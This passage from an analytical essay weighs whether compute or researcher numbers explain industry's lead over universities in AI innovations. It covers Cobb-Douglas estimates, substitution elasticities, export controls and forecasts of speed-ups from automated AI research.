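The fall in publications adds to the effect of company secrecy. If a researcher has as many good ideas after the move as before but publishes 65% fewer papers, a study based on papers will find only about a third as many of those ideas. The researcher may also have fewer publishable ideas after the move because product work takes up time. The data can't separate these explanations.

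There is less evidence on whether researchers change topics when they move. Hagendorff and Meding cite research that found a narrower range of topics in corporate machine learning than in academic work. Newcomers may adopt their employer's priorities, or companies may hire people who already work on the topics they want. A comparison between sectors can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some researchers keep a university post while working for a company. The census study found that AI academics have received a growing share of their income from second jobs since about 2017. Hagendorff and Meding warn that they couldn't detect authors who had both kinds of employer but listed only one. Some papers that look purely academic may therefore have authors who also work for a company.

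Senior researchers also move between companies. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who proposed the form of attention used in the Transformer, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced within 48 hours of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher departures raise doubts about ability to win* (2026). Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. Jumper went to Anthropic, as did Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on the protein-structure model AlphaFold, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

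Moves like these don't affect the split between universities and companies. But people take their experience with them even if they keep their old employer's secrets, so they may help spread unpublished methods. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a method that spread quickly this way would look like shared progress.

### Credit for people trained elsewhere

Hagendorff and Meding caution that hiring also makes industry's lead in citations hard to interpret. When a company hires a successful academic, that person's later papers count as industry research, even though the researcher trained and built a reputation at a university.

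The same problem affects counts of innovations. Suppose that 100 people finish a PhD and that 20 of them will each invent one method that ends up in a leading model, wherever they work and however many chips they can use. If companies hire 65 of the 100 at random, they will get about 13 of the 20 inventors. If they are good at spotting talent and hire 16 of the inventors, they will produce 80% of the inventions, about the same as industry's share of Barnett's catalogue.

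When researchers change employer, the date of a paper can determine whether it counts as academic or industrial work. Geoffrey Hinton was a professor at the University of Toronto when he and two graduate students built AlexNet in 2012. The following year Google bought a start-up that had grown out of his lab, and all three went to work there. Anything they published at Google would count towards industry's total, though they had developed their approach in Toronto.

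Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing people with similar records. Adjusting for past work and other factors removed only about 30% of the citation gap that Liang and colleagues found, so hiring successful people probably doesn't explain all of it. But past citations are a poor measure of talent at the start of a career, when a researcher has published very little. Google was trying to recruit Birnbaum's student for promise that a publication record might not yet have shown.

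Even if companies hire the best researchers, those researchers may achieve more there than they would elsewhere, because they have better hardware, more engineers and colleagues working on the same problem. Aidan Gomez, for example, worked on the Transformer at Google with seven co-authors whom he might not have found at a university.

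## Does the pattern point to compute or to researcher numbers?

Universities publish several times as many machine-learning papers as companies, but they produced only 7 of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue. If the number of papers is a fair guide to how many people are looking for new methods, and discovery depended only on that number, universities should have found most of the 36. Company researchers must have some other advantage, and compute is the obvious candidate.

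### Innovations per researcher

Hao and colleagues' study of foundation models includes 1,425 papers led by industry researchers and 4,851 led by academics. The catalogue lists 29 adopted innovations from industry and 7 from academia. Dividing these counts by the paper totals gives about 20 innovations per thousand industry papers and 1.4 per thousand academic papers, so industry's rate is about 14 times as high.

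Economists often model output with a formula called a Cobb-Douglas function:

innovations = A × L¹⁻ᵇ × Kᵇ

L is the number of researchers, K is their compute, and b is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1. A stands for everything else, such as talent. Dividing both sides by L gives the output per researcher:

innovations / L = A × (K / L)ᵇ

If A is the same in both sectors, the 14-fold difference in output must equal the ratio of compute per researcher raised to the power b. Papers from NeurIPS 2021 suggest a fivefold difference in hardware, which would require b to be about 1.6. This is impossible in the model, because researchers would have a negative weight, so hiring more of them would reduce the number of innovations. If company researchers have 100 times as much compute, b is about 0.57, and if they have 1,000 times, it is about 0.38.

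However, paper counts are a poor substitute for researcher counts. The catalogue's innovations date from 2014 to 2024, while the papers are all from 2022 to 2024. Company researchers also seem to publish less. The Becker Friedman Institute study found that academics who move permanently to industry write 65% fewer papers a year. If the same is true of company researchers in general, each industry paper represents almost three times as many people as an academic one, and the 14-fold difference shrinks to fivefold.

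The same study also counted people directly and found that 68% of its AI researchers worked in industry by 2019. If all the others worked at universities, industry produced 81% of the innovations with 68% of the researchers, and its output per researcher was only about twice as high. The value of b depends heavily on which of these figures is right:

| Compute per researcher, industry relative to academia | b if industry's rate is 14 times academia's | b if it is 5 times | b if it is twice |
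|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.6 (impossible) | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 100 times | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 times | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The count of people probably includes many who build products and don't look for new methods, so a twofold difference is likely too low, while 14-fold is likely too high. Still, the number of researchers could explain much more of industry's lead than the paper counts suggest.

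The gap in compute is also uncertain. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. That would pay 2,000 people $350,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI says a junior research scientist earns there. Denain and Wu's estimate of $5 billion for research compute would then be $2.5 million per person. At the rental prices they assume, that would rent 95 to 190 H100-class chips for a full year, or 24 to 48 times the academic's four GPUs. With that gap, b would be 0.68 to 0.83 using the paper counts but only about 0.2 using the count of people.

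Ho and Whitfill instead estimate the weight of compute from its share of research spending, which the weight should equal in a competitive market. They put that share at 59 to 75% for OpenAI and use 0.67 as their central estimate. This is close to the paper-count result, but the agreement may well be a coincidence, because their figure covers one company in one year, while the catalogue covers a decade in which the gap in compute changed enormously.

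### Other advantages that companies have

Assuming that A is equal attributes to compute the effects of every other advantage that companies have. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) point out that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, so a comparison between sectors can't easily separate their effects.

Talent could matter a great deal. Companies hire proven academics, and the richest ones pay the most. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. In a survey cited by Tom Davidson of Forethought in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The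 median guess was six times as fast. If companies had a similar advantage over universities, little of the 14-fold difference would remain for compute to explain. But the figure is based on guesses by eight people, and it compares people within one company.

Companies also have more engineering support. Large training runs often break down because of faulty hardware, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that engineers then have to repair them by hand. PhD students tend to work alone or in small teams without such help.

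Compute probably wasn't the main difference between DeepMind and academic researchers in the case of AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model. DeepMind trained it with about 3×10²¹ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, using about half as much compute and knowing only the general design of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics could evidently run a project of nearly that size, but DeepMind built its model first and got better results.

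The two sectors also have different aims. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies value small improvements in well-explored areas, while academics look for new scientific insights, which are less likely to come from those areas. A catalogue of methods for pretraining language models will include more work from whichever sector focuses on pretraining. Only 13% of the papers Hao and colleagues studied were mainly about pretraining. If industry papers were three times as likely as academic ones to be about it, that alone would reduce the difference from 14-fold to less than fivefold.

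Finally, developers favour their own methods. Removing the five methods that DeepSeek both invented and used lowers the ratio from 14 to 12, so this preference probably matters less than talent or focus. However, these factors multiply, so a few modest advantages could account for most of the gap.

The citation data from Chen and colleagues are another hint that compute isn't the whole explanation. Papers that used more GPUs did better on several citation measures and won more awards, but the results for papers that used newer, faster GPUs were less consistent. If computing power were responsible, faster chips should help as reliably as additional ones. The number of GPUs may partly reflect something else, such as a larger or better-funded group.

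### The argument that compute is the limit

Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses the origin of innovations as direct evidence in this debate. He writes that "many of the most notable innovations have come from those with the most compute", and gives Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models as examples, all of which came from Google or OpenAI. He argues that labs need compute to test methods at scale, and that rich labs gain the most from innovations that depend on scale.

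Ho acknowledges in a footnote that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, even if the labs that made them had plenty, but he finds the pattern "still telling". The objection is strong for the Transformer, whose experiments a university could have afforded. Google's advantage there may have been the eight people it brought together. The objection is weaker for scaling laws, because DeepMind's work on them took far more compute.

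His examples also come from labs that, as he says, "probably have the best talent". The comparison would be more informative if the compute-rich and compute-poor labs had similar staff and aims. DeepSeek is a closer match to OpenAI in these respects than a university is. It has had far less compute than OpenAI, yet it invented multi-head latent attention and GRPO, a simplified form of reinforcement learning now popular for training reasoning models. Nobody can compare its output fairly with OpenAI's, though, because OpenAI publishes so little.

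Ho and Parker Whitfill have suggested checking more systematically whether progress comes mostly from labs with plenty of compute or from the same researchers repeatedly. If an inventor kept producing important methods after moving to a lab with much less compute, that would point to talent. A catalogue of 36 methods is too small for this test.

Ho and Whitfill also say that academic work makes the productivity of AI research harder to measure. Residual connections came from computer vision, and OpenAI often draws on university research. Studies that count only the staff and chips of AI companies leave out this contribution. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in total effort and make each unit of effort look more productive. But they say methods from outside the large companies may tend to be much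 less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at full scale.

### The argument that researchers are the limit

Researchers have tended to say that they need people more than compute. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, mostly in the summer of 2022. About two-thirds worked at universities and most of the rest in companies. When asked about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data.

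If their budget doubled, 52% of respondents said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one because of insufficient compute. Gelles and colleagues conclude that "for most, talent is a greater constraint than compute".

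The answers give mixed evidence that academics lack only hardware. Academic and industry respondents reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, although companies may have used faster chips. Academics were not significantly more worried about future access to compute, but they were more likely to say that their need for it had grown faster than their supply.

There are good reasons not to apply these results to today's language models. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered robotics and many other subjects. Researchers also choose projects that suit their resources, and one respondent described deliberately picking projects that weren't held back by a lack of compute or data. A researcher who has given up on compute-heavy ideas won't report having to reject them. The respondents who already used the most compute, whose work probably most resembles the development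 of leading models, were the most worried about getting enough, and the academics among them were the most worried of all.

### Whether one can replace the other

Compute and researchers could both be scarce, but more of one might still make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can keep speeding up its research by adding people alone. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra people eventually achieve almost nothing without more chips. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes σ is exactly 1.

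Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should respond by using much more compute per employee. The regression is:

ln(K / L) = constant + σ ln(w / r)

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The estimated σ was 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more compute per employee. On this evidence, researchers can readily replace compute.

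The second model assumes that researchers need enough compute for experiments close in size to the largest models, so each experiment costs more as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu measure the supply of experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies didn't replace experiments with people. The estimated σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make people and large experiments perfect complements. The estimate fits the sceptics' view that "eventually, ideas need to be tested out in compute-intensive, experimental verification".

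The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong.

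Davidson disputes the idea that compute sets a hard limit. Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital outside AI research, such as 0.7 in US manufacturing, come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, but predictions about AI research have to extend them across many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Researchers can design better experiments, run smaller ones or stop unpromising ones early, and a more efficient algorithm lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

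A commenter on the article argues that compute and research labour are not strong complements. Since AlexNet, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If they were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but they spend heavily on both. Davidson accepts this as a strong objection to the simple model but not to the version based on large experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed far less.

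He objects to that version himself because progress hasn't slowed even though the largest experiments have become rarer. Another commenter replies that they may not have become rarer within a single company. If the budget for a model rises from $1 million to $100 million, a company can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the full size by spending an extra 50%. Good records of companies' experiments might settle the matter, but none are public.

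### When access to compute changes

A better test would change the amount of compute but keep the same researchers. US export controls come closest to this. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to research elsewhere, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adapting them by training only a few parameters. They also tracked how often developers copied public code for language models to build on it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

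The timing suggests that scarcity changed what people worked on. It can't show that the controls caused the shift, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and the Chinese government was already promoting open-source AI. The measures also cover topics and activity, not how many useful methods researchers found. DeepSeek developed new methods under the controls and trained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made to comply with them. Nobody can say whether the shortage helped or hurt DeepSeek without knowing what the same team would have found with unrestricted chips.

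Grants of public computing time could provide a cleaner comparison. A study could take applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant and count how many methods from each group developers later adopted. Governments have had reason to pay for such a study. Gelles and colleagues describe proposals for a $2.25 billion US national research resource, whose supporters assumed that a lack of compute was holding academics back. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* argues that shared resources can narrow the gap but doesn't measure what recipients discover.

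Individual successes, such as the diffusion models that Berkeley researchers trained on machines from Google, have no comparison group to show what the researchers would have done without that compute. In China, government-sponsored labs receive unusually generous funding and compute, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, and Chinese research organisations have built a notable share of the large models from outside industry. This suggests that public institutions build large models when they have the funding and compute, but it doesn't show that they also invent more methods.

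The most direct test would be to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Random allocation would remove differences in talent and aims, which comparing universities with companies cannot do. Their article reports no results, and in February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still listed the effect of limiting researchers' compute among the questions worth studying. But only a few companies could provide budgets large enough to test methods at full scale, and a trial lasting a few months might miss ideas that take years to develop.

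### Adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips

The answer matters most for companies that hope to automate their research. The table shows how much faster a company would find new methods, under different assumptions, if AI gave it the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers while its research compute stayed the same. Chan and colleagues consider an increase of about that size possible. Compute and researchers start with equal weight, as in Davidson's article, in all but the two Cobb-Douglas rows.

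| Assumption | Speed-up with 1,000 times as many researchers | Speed-up with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | none | none |
| As in US manufacturing (σ = 0.7) | about 5 times | about 6 times |
| Low end of Davidson's likely range (σ = 0.83) | about 10 times | 32 times |
| Cobb-Douglas with b = 0.67 | about 10 times | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas with b = 0.38 | about 70 times | no limit |
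| Whitfill and Wu's first model (σ = 2.58) | about 330 times | no limit |

A tenfold speed-up might not last, because ideas get harder to find. To sustain it, each improvement has to help produce the next one fast enough to offset that difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such a feedback loop is possible. Ho and Whitfill express the condition as a number, r, the return to research. If doubling all the research inputs more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is above 1, and progress can keep accelerating.

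When the number of chips is fixed, research labor is the only input that can grow. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the return must therefore be multiplied by 1 − b, where b is the weight on compute. With b at 0.67, the return falls to a third of its value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

The result depends on both b and the past rate of progress, which the method compares with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute. If better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the adjusted return is 0.32 if b is 0.67, and 0.67 if b is 0.38. Ho has since raised his best guess to tenfold a year, which raises those returns to 0.66 and 1.4. The same history of progress therefore implies a burst that fades if b is 0.67, but continuing acceleration if b is 0.38. The difference between universities and companies is compatible with both values.

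Davidson would object that multiplying by 1 − b is too pessimistic, because better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so in effect both inputs grow. The objection holds only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size. If they always need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and all the efficiency gains go into making those models more capable, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

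A fixed stock of chips would also remove one source of past progress. Davidson concedes that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do if the scale stopped increasing. Forethought illustrates the possible effect with figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. When training compute grows as it did historically, better methods double efficiency about every 7 months. When every training run is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubles every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain comes from the Transformer.

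However, history may be a poor guide here. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may make different methods available. If AI takes over the research only after training runs reach 10³² FLOP, it might find many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Even with plenty of compute, a million researchers may slow one another down. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and somebody has to divide up the work and combine the findings. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that these coordination problems could limit progress after AI has taken over the research. Universities may already have a version of this problem, since thousands of small groups choose their own topics and nobody is responsible for combining their results into a single model.

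Despite these disagreements, the forecasts are fairly close. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone will multiply effective compute by at least 100,000 within a year, even with limited chips. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong constraint, gives an advance of roughly that size a chance of about 15%.
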